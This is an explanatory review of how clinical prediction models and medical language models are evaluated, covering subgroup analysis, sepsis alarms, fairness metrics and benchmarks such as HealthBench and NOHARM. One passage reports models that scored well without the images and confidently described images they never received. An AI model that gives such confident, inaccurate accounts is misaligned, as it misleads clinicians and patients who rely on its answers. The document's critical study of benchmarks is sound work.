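The researchers tried three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can label finer categories in the test set, but only ones they think of. Someone can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders, clustering barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about.

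A study of mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, found that networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled or twisted, even after the researchers adjusted for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so an audit of only those two characteristics would not have found the weakness.

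### Similar scores, different failures

Two models with the same headline score can fail on different patients. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho found that models with similar overall performance gave substantially different predictions for individuals and subgroups, and that no algorithm was best in every subgroup.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) gives this disagreement a formula. Take all the models whose overall AUROC is within a small margin of the best one. For a subgroup S, the disagreement is

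M(S) = the largest difference in AUROC within S between any two of these models

Two models might have overall AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.845, but AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 among patients over 80. The models differ by 0.10 in that group but by only 0.005 overall, so a hospital could learn almost nothing from the overall difference about which model would serve those patients better.

Searching for patient groups in which a model performs differently still requires choosing a metric, because the groups found depend on it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) repeatedly splits patients by their characteristics to find such groups for risk models. Models with similar overall results differed substantially in calibration within subgroups. For several models, performance varied with age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a grade of heart failure after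 a heart attack), but the exact groups changed with the performance measure. Many of the patterns held up in separate data.

### Overall values that subgroups cannot reproduce

Some measures are collapsible, meaning the overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values. The Brier score is collapsible because it is an average over patients. Net benefit at a fixed threshold is collapsible too. AUROC is not collapsible, because it also counts pairs in which the two patients come from different groups.

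Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, supplies a widely used sepsis alarm, a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The table uses one of the paper's three definitions of sepsis, the Adult Sepsis Event, which US health authorities designed for surveillance.

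| Type of visit | Visits | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, not admitted | 135,163 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 3,020 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 655 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 199 | 0.60 |
| Admitted from obstetrics | 1,397 | 1 | 0.04 |
| All visits | 198,494 | 3,881 | 0.85 |

All but seven of the sepsis cases belong to groups with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.69, yet the overall AUROC is 0.85. The overall value is higher because only 17% of the pairs used to calculate it compare two patients with the same type of visit. In 69% of the pairs, the patient without sepsis was never admitted. Most of these patients were presumably much less ill, so they were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis.

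The overall AUROC of 0.85 suits an alarm that runs on everyone who arrives at the hospital, since staff don't yet know who will be admitted. But it overstates how well the alarm will separate patients on a ward.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model ranks men perfectly and women perfectly, but gives every woman a lower risk than every man. If the two groups are the same size and half of each has the condition, the AUROC is 1 in each group but only 0.75 overall. Comparing the two groups' AUROCs would reveal no problem, but a threshold between the women's risks and the men's would send every man and no woman for treatment.

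### Measures of fairness

Researchers have developed many measures for comparing well-known groups, such as those defined by sex or race. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care.

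Of the 63 metrics, 48 compare a model's performance between groups. Twelve of these compare discrimination, five compare calibration, five compare overall scores such as the Brier score, and 25 compare classifications, for example by sensitivity or accuracy. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. The remaining 15 metrics don't use outcomes and mostly check whether the model treats groups alike, for instance by flagging the same share of each. A perfect model can fail such a test if the condition is more common in one group.

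Subgroup net benefit is net benefit calculated separately for each group. According to THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, attempts to make algorithms fair often worsen results for the groups that a model served well, without improving them for the others. A metric that rewards only equality would score this the same as progress. Matos and colleagues report that some researchers would replace the goal of equality with a minimum acceptable performance for each group, because performance can naturally differ between groups.

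### Ranges of risk

AUROC can be read as a model's average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, but a clinic uses only a small part of that range. *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* gives an example with an AUROC of 82%, where the average sensitivity is 67% in the third of the range with the lowest false positive rates, 84% in the middle third and 94% in the last. A clinic that can't accept a false positive rate above 33% should therefore expect a sensitivity nearer 67%. Every useful model has lower sensitivity where false positives are rare, but ranking models by AUROC can mislead because two models with an AUROC of 82% can differ greatly in the part of the range that the clinic will use.

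The Epic model's performance also varied with how urgently patients needed care, and was worst in the group where sepsis was most common. Using Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent, 0.1% of whom had sepsis. Among those who needed immediate care, 18% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74.

Errors in the predicted risks are even easier to miss, because AUROC does not measure them. Flores, Smith and colleagues examined how well APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care, predicted death in hospital, using the public part of the US eICU dataset. AUROC and accuracy were higher for African American patients than for white patients, but a log score limited to the range of death rates in the two groups was worse for African American patients.

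To find out why, they first separated the effect of prevalence (here, the death rate), which changes accuracy even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They reweighted the patients to give both groups the same death rate and compared the model's accuracy again. Accuracy was now lower for African American patients at every death rate in the range, so their original advantage came entirely from the difference in death rates.

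They then separated calibration from discrimination. For each group, they corrected the predicted risks as well as possible without reordering the patients, then recalculated the score. The improvement measures the loss from miscalibration, and what remains reflects discrimination. The model discriminated better among African American patients, which fits the higher AUROC. But it was badly miscalibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, and the loss from miscalibration outweighed the gain from better discrimination.

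The sample is too small to support general conclusions. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were African American, so only around one in 100 was an African American patient who died. Flores, Smith and colleagues report that the confidence intervals rule out any firm conclusion. In the full dataset, the same pattern was much smaller, and the model's quality was similar for the two groups. The example shows how AUROC and accuracy can mislead together, but it is not evidence that APACHE IV is unfair.

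### Warnings that come too late

A sepsis alarm is useful only if it gives doctors new information before they act. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, an external validation by Wong and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, or about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. But the model keeps updating its score and can raise many alerts for the same patient. *Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts per true case in that Michigan study.

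*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 1 of the model had AUROCs ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations.

Version 1 probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, a high score may only reflect the doctor's suspicion. If the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the score still counts as a correct early warning. Kamran and colleagues (2024) therefore developed a way to evaluate only the predictions made before treatment began.

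Dutta and colleagues applied this method to version 2, a different type of model that each hospital system trains on its own records. They ran it silently for about five and a half months in 2024, so its scores could not influence the doctors. Its weekly performance did not decline. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, and it was the same when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. That was almost guaranteed, because the study defined the onset of Sepsis-3 by the first culture or antibiotics.

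Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the model's AUROC fell to 0.75, but its AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, probably because the restriction changed the share of patients with sepsis. A hospital that relied on AUPRC could conclude that the model worked better before doctors suspected sepsis, while one that relied on AUROC could conclude that it worked worse.

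*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version. The table gives results for an alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site, except for the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, and the last row.

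| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC for sepsis in the next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

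Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but AUROC doesn't measure how early the warnings came. Emory had a much higher AUROC than Michigan, but its median warning time was less than two hours, compared with more than seven in Michigan. The model wasn't necessarily more useful in Michigan, where its alerts were less often right, but a hospital would want to know both the AUROC and the warning time.

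On the developer's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. In Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients had been counted as missed, the sensitivity there would have been 42% instead of 60%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that an alert would not have helped, but the AUROC can't show whether this was so because it was calculated without them.

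The study also measured performance up to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, used as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. This looks better than the result at Mass General Brigham, but clinicians at the four sites could see the alerts. Some may have placed these orders because of an alert, which would make the model appear to predict sepsis before they suspected it.

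When a model makes repeated predictions, researchers need to agree on a metric and also on whether to count visits or individual predictions, how far ahead the model should look, and when to stop counting. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) found several methods in use and noted that most studies poorly described what they were estimating.

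### Splitting the headline by group and cause

Supporters of a headline metric can reply that many of these failures are faults of AUROC. If a score is an average over patients, an analyst can calculate it for each group and see exactly how much each contributes to the total. The eICU analysis broke down a proper score this way. Flores, Smith and colleagues stress that the effects of prevalence, calibration and discrimination were all in the same units, so nobody had to decide how to weigh a difference in AUROC against a difference in calibration. The same is true of the decision-curve log score, which averages net benefit over a range of prevalences.

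This reply works when the groups are known and the units mean the same thing for everyone. The second condition can fail even for net benefit. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) compares SCORE2, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk, with giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment. At a 3% threshold, the calculator has the higher net benefit among women (0.0324 against 0.0289), while treating everyone is better among men. When equal numbers of men and women are combined, the calculator has the higher net benefit.

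Adding the two results assumes that treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is worth the same in men and women. If it were worth more than about 2.16 times as much in men, treating everyone would be better overall, and the combined net benefit would favor the wrong policy. The 3% threshold was chosen to create this conflict, so the example doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Good calibration in each group should prevent them, because a well-calibrated model should never do worse than the better of the two simple policies. But a combined score doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated in each group.

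### Making the worst group the headline

Another option is to rank models by their result in the group where they do worst, an idea known as minimax fairness. Good results in one group then can't offset a failure in another, and making a model worse for the groups where it does well would not improve its score.

A headline metric that reports only the worst-performing group depends heavily on chance when the groups are small. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 40 patients with the condition. More than half the time, at least one group will show a sensitivity of 80% or less by chance. Competitions would need a minimum group size, which would leave out the rare groups that the method should protect.

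Worst-group scores also depend on the measure. The raw Brier score varies with prevalence, so the worst group will often be the one with a prevalence closest to 50%, even if the model is just as informative there. With AUROC, a model that ranks patients perfectly within each sex but places all women below all men would get a perfect worst-group score. Net benefit relative to the best simple policy avoids both problems, but requires a threshold for each group.

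### Failures that neither approach catches

Both approaches need someone to define the groups first. If nobody records which X-rays show a chest drain, no calculation by group can reveal the problem. Finding no difference between groups is also weak evidence that none exists. *KAISEN* (2026) points out that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the audit covered the wrong characteristics, or that the group was too small to test.

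Reporting a score by subgroup also can't show that a model predicts the wrong outcome. Matos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US model that used the cost of care as a stand-in for patients' future health needs. Because of unequal access to care, it underestimated the needs of Black patients. A model can make this error while predicting costs accurately in every group, so its worst-group score could be excellent. Patients excluded before the analysis, like the Michigan sepsis cases, are also missing from every subgroup result. Predictions made after doctors have begun treatment inflate results in every group unless someone removes them.

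Many machine-learning models start training from random values, so retraining one on the same data can give a patient a different risk estimate. These changes can cancel out across patients, leaving the overall and subgroup scores almost the same. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes measuring how often a patient's recommendation changes between training runs at a given threshold. In simulations and in data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, models with comparable overall scores differed substantially on this measure, and more complex models often gave less stable risk estimates. A developer can check for this instability by retraining the model several times, but a hospital that buys a finished model usually can't.

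## Single scores for medical language models

A language model that answers medical questions usually writes advice instead of estimating a risk. The advice contains no probability, no ranking of patients and nothing to compare with a decision threshold, so researchers can't calculate a Brier score, an AUROC or a net benefit from it. An answer also has many parts, each of which can be right, wrong or missing. Someone who asks about a persistent cough might get a likely cause, a suggested medicine, a list of warning signs and advice to see a doctor within a week.

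For years developers tested models on multiple-choice exam questions, which they could score by accuracy. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a score of 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 on one such set, MedQA. It also cites a review in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that multiple-choice questions don't indicate actual performance even for human doctors.

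Exam scores also no longer distinguish the best models from one another. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on eight shortlisted benchmarks and dropped three that covered medical knowledge because the scores were too close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks therefore grade written answers, but most still report a single score.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a percentage

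OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to build it (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and harmful suggestions and positive points for helpful content (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

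A second language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

The headline figure is the average over conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

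An answer can score below zero, and researchers handle negative scores differently. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each one to zero before averaging, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* keeps them. If a model scores 100% on one conversation and −50% on another, its average is 25% when negative scores are kept and 50% when they are raised to zero. Raising them to zero can give a dangerous answer the same score as a useless one.

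Like the decision threshold in net benefit, the points set how much help makes up for how much harm. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that the people who set HealthBench's weights give no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. The PhysioNet committee's sepsis points have a similar weakness, but they are a single set of values that anyone can inspect. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, so few readers could check whether the weights are consistent.

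### A dangerous answer with the better score

In a hypothetical example of what the formula allows, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about a sore knee. Ibuprofen is dangerous for him because taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol first | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Lists signs that he should see a doctor | +8 | +8 | +8 |
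| Suggests rest, ice and gentle exercise | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Asks about injuries and other medicines | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Suggests ibuprofen if paracetamol isn't enough | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/32 = 69% | 19/32 = 59% |

Answer A could put the patient in hospital, but it scores ten percentage points higher than answer B, which is shorter and safer. The penalty is already the largest the scale allows, and it lowers the percentage score by less as the list of helpful criteria grows. If the physicians had added another 32 points of useful detail and answer A had included all of it, its score would have been 54/64, or 84%.

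Physicians can protect against this by writing several negative criteria for the same danger. The example also doesn't show how often such reversals occur, but when they do, the average doesn't reveal them. A model could gain ten points by becoming more thorough or by becoming less dangerous, and these improvements matter very differently to patients.

### The worst of several answers

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. HealthBench therefore has a second score. Researchers collect several answers to each conversation, keep the lowest score, and average these lowest scores across conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, scores drop by about a third when only the worst answers count, and models remain unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

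The worst-case figure shows how consistent a model is. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to a question, the average score barely falls, but there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 answers is dangerous. In a service with millions of users, rare bad answers reach many people.

A model's worst-case score falls as researchers collect more answers, so two models' scores are comparable only if researchers collect the same number of answers from each. The score is also based on the answer with the fewest points, which may not be the most harmful one. For example, if a model gave answers A and B to the man with the sore knee, its worst-of-two score would be B's.

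### Which conversations and which criteria

OpenAI also publishes two variants of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians have validated. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 67.2% on the full benchmark, 46.2% on Hard and 95.7% on Consensus. The smaller version of that model scored about six points lower on Hard (40.3%) but slightly higher on Consensus (96.5%). GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.0% on Hard, probably because its average was negative and the scale stops at zero.

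By late 2026 the full benchmark no longer separated current models well, so the InclusionMed Collaboration excluded it and kept its successor, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI released the successor in April 2026, using questions from clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, explain that its 525 cases come from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and models. Some of the cases are deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer. The scoring formula is essentially the same, but it adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

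In OpenAI's original figures, physicians' answers scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product based on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0%. A physician who writes three correct sentences to a colleague loses points for leaving out anything in the criteria that the colleague already knows, so these scores don't mean that doctors give worse advice than the models in practice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives more recent scores.

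| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested its competitor Anthropic's Claude models and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked an answer from Fable 5.1, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead. Scoring blocked answers as zero would have been equally defensible and would have lowered Fable 5.1's score. The same problem of how to score missing answers arose with the colon polyps that one network could not classify.

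### The grader is part of the measure

Two laboratories that use the same criteria can get very different scores if different models do the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-120b with scores from other graders. With Gemma-4-31B as the grader, the score was 6.9 points higher on HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, but 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 16.3 points higher on HealthBench and 27.4 points higher on HealthBench Hard. These shifts are larger than most gaps between competing models.

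Changing the grader doesn't always change the conclusions. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a training method that its developers tested with two graders, GPT-4.1 and o3. The method improved accuracy from 0.644 to 0.686 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and from 0.650 to 0.688 with o3, and the two graders also agreed closely on the other four qualities. Both graders came from OpenAI, which may explain part of the agreement. A ranking with one fixed grader can therefore be reasonable even when scores from different graders aren't comparable.

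Small decisions in the testing software can also change a score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested a system their company, TietAI, had built. The standard software passes on only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 cases include a follow-up question. In one case, the user asks about a diet and then for a table of permitted foods, but the system receives only the request for a table. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score from 61.0% to 66.0% without any change to the system. The company's final version beat ChatGPT for Clinicians by only 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, and OpenAI hasn't said how it handled follow-up questions.

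### NOHARM and the harm of leaving something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark around actions instead of qualities. It uses 100 questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, covering ten specialties, and the 2026 revision adds 1,000 variants of these cases. For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, 4,249 in all, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should do it, and leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't, and recommending it is a harm of commission.

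The farther a rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the harm. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harms, 2 and 8 moderate ones, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all the physicians agree.

The headline score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and weights actions 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. F1 suits this task because it doesn't require counting all the inappropriate actions an answer left out, which nobody can do. For example, a case with one severe, two moderate and five mild appropriate actions is worth 24 + 16 + 5 = 45 points.

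| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the most important action | 100% | 21/45 = 47% | 0.64 | Yes |
| Only the most important action | 100% | 24/45 = 53% | 0.70 | No |
| Everything, plus one severely harmful action | 45/69 = 65% | 100% | 0.79 | Yes |

With the weights, the plan with the one vital action scores higher than the plan with the other seven. But the plan with a severely harmful recommendation still scores highest, so being thorough can offset a dangerous recommendation in this score too. Wu and colleagues separately report the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which doesn't have this problem.

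Wu and colleagues searched a grid of possible weights and chose 1:8:24, the lowest weights that gave a stable ranking of models. These weights don't express a judgement that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and the ranking isn't necessarily the one that patients or physicians would choose.

Across 20 language models and four clinical tools, the share of cases in which the system's answer had potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system did better than that baseline. The baseline plays the same role as the treat-no-one line on a decision curve.

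The grading software was strict, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Some omissions concerned advice and follow-up appointments that a general doctor might not consider part of the job. The rates describe what could happen if someone followed the answers exactly, so they aren't estimates of how many patients these systems harm.

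A score for the system alone doesn't predict how doctors will perform with it. In a randomised study, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with AI and some without. AI access improved the plans, but physicians often left out good suggestions from the model and still scored lower than many models did alone. If they had adopted every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model as they had used it.

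### Collections of benchmarks

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, with benchmarks for many clinical tasks. Nigam Shah of Stanford, a co-author, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that the field had to move beyond question-and-answer tests on which models already score near the top. He praised HealthBench for grading each answer against physicians' criteria. MedHELM uses several language models as judges to limit the bias of any one model. Many of its datasets are private, however, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the tests.

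*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges but only public data. It tests 61 models on 30 benchmarks, which are divided into two parts with separate rankings. One part contains tasks with answers that software can check, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. The other contains open-ended tasks that language models grade, including HealthBench. The models in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026.

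| Model | Place on checkable tasks | Place on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | 8 | 3 |

(Only 12 models have a place on the open-ended list, so the two columns aren't on quite the same scale.)

A hospital choosing a tool to code diagnoses could reasonably pick a different model from one choosing a tool to answer patients. GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on the open-ended tasks, which could have favoured OpenAI's models. But Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models also did best on NOHARM when Claude and Gemini did the grading.

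Medmarks ranks models by their win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beats the others. Win rates let researchers combine tests with different scales, but they depend on which other models are included. They also can't show whether the top-ranked model is good enough to use.

The InclusionMed Collaboration provides the most recent comparison. It tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional and four other benchmarks, and averaged the five scores with equal weights. The other four cover difficult diagnoses, work in electronic health records, medical computing tasks, and administrative work such as insurance approvals. The last column of the table shows a part of HealthBench Professional, the questions about safety and ethics. (The overall scores of the last two models follow from their published scores by role.)

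| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Carrying out tasks | Administration | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 25.3 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 22.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 25.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 36.1 | 16.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
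| Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 24.9 | 49.1 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth overall but leads on reasoning and on safety and ethics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks above Grok 4.7 overall, but its safety and ethics score is less than half of Grok's. The safety and ethics score covers a category of questions and doesn't directly measure how often a model gives harmful advice, but a hospital would want to investigate a low score.

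The ranking depends heavily on weighting the five benchmarks equally. Four of them cover the work of healthcare professionals and one covers administration. If these two kinds of work counted equally, GPT-6 Astra would drop from fourth to seventh. The computing benchmark has only 22 cases and a fifth of the weight, so one case can move a model's overall score by up to 0.9 points, while the top three models are 0.2 points apart. None of the five benchmarks mainly tests advice to patients, so the index provides little evidence of how well the models perform when used the way most members of the public use them.

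### Good scores that small changes can undo

A benchmark score can overstate ability if a model relies on features of the test. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which models scored high on exam questions and scans even when researchers removed the images, and confidently described images they never received. Someone who saw only the accuracy score would assume the model could interpret a scan.

NOHARM also tests models on variants of each case. Specialists chose changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, although the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general models. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options in multiple-choice questions affected models' answers, particularly for smaller models and Grok 4. An average over one version of each question would not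 show these effects. Researchers could include the variants in the headline score, as Wu and colleagues do, or report the drop separately, which would show whether a model is weak overall or just sensitive to irrelevant changes.

### Scoring the process and the cost

Some newer systems do more than answer questions: they search records, order tests and write prescriptions over many steps. Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks for these systems should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as the final output. A score for the final diagnosis alone would rank two systems equally if both correctly diagnosed appendicitis, even if one used a physical examination and an ultrasound and the other used three scans and a needless biopsy.

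PhysicianBench, one of the five InclusionMed benchmarks, checks the steps a system takes in 100 cases in an artificial health record system. The cases contain 670 checkpoints, and a system passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The ten leading models together failed 912 checkpoints, or about 14% of their combined total. If failures were independent, a model with that failure rate would pass only about 38% of cases.

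This rule prevents good work elsewhere from cancelling out a dangerous order, but it has the opposite fault to HealthBench's formula, because a model that omits a line from a note fails the case just like one that prescribes the wrong drug. The checkpoint results are more informative than the pass rate. Clinical reasoning accounted for just over half of the failures, partly because it was the most common type of checkpoint. Carrying out actions had the highest failure rate, with a median of 17.4%.

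A comparison can report cost alongside performance. The InclusionMed Collaboration plots each model's index score against the average price of running it on a task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 48.9, but they cost $4.12 and $1.68 per task. Kimi K3 scores 37.9 at $1.51, while GPT-5.6 Luna scores 36.9 at about six cents. Five of the 22 models lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model scores at least as high for less money or higher for the same money. A buyer can discard the other 17 without deciding how much a point is worth, but has to decide that to choose among the five.

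These figures cover only the price of running the model. A system that orders unnecessary scans could look cheap on this plot but be expensive for the hospital, and it would harm patients through radiation and false alarms. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to cover resources in this wider sense. NOHARM leaves out financial costs because its raters judged only medical harm to the patient.

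### How far clinicians agree

All these scores depend on clinicians' judgements of what a good answer contains. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which 15 clinicians rated 250 answers, images and videos, most of them from AI, on ten qualities such as accuracy, safety and empathy. On a four-point scale, two clinicians gave the same rating 30.8–53.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Random ratings would match 25% of the time. After the researchers merged the ratings into broader categories, agreement rose to 59.3–79.6%.

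The physicians who rated NOHARM's actions seem to agree much more. For 95.5% of the actions they considered clearly right or wrong, all three ratings fell within three neighbouring points on the nine-point scale. This is a looser standard than an exact match, and the researchers had kept only cases on which the specialists agreed. But the task was also easier, because whether a patient needs a urine test is a narrower question than whether an answer is complete or empathetic. A headline score based on specific actions is therefore likely to be more reproducible than one based on general impressions, although it doesn't measure kindness or clarity.

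Language models used as judges can disagree even more. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which their agreement on absolute scores was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although each judge was consistent with itself. Graders do better when they only have to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as often as physicians agreed with each other. On NOHARM, agreement on a similar scale was 0.80 between the grading software and physicians and 0.78 between physicians.

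### Benchmark scores in publicity

Companies often quote these scores without the details that determine them. In April, Optometry Times (2026) repeated OpenAI's report that ChatGPT for Clinicians had outperformed other models and physicians on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark OpenAI designed. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also writes the test, though their company advertises its score on the benchmark.

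OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares models' answers with answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. A separate panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model available to free users, higher than the physicians' answers on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. This comparison doesn't depend on weighted criteria or an automated grader, so it addresses some of the objections to HealthBench, but OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the study.

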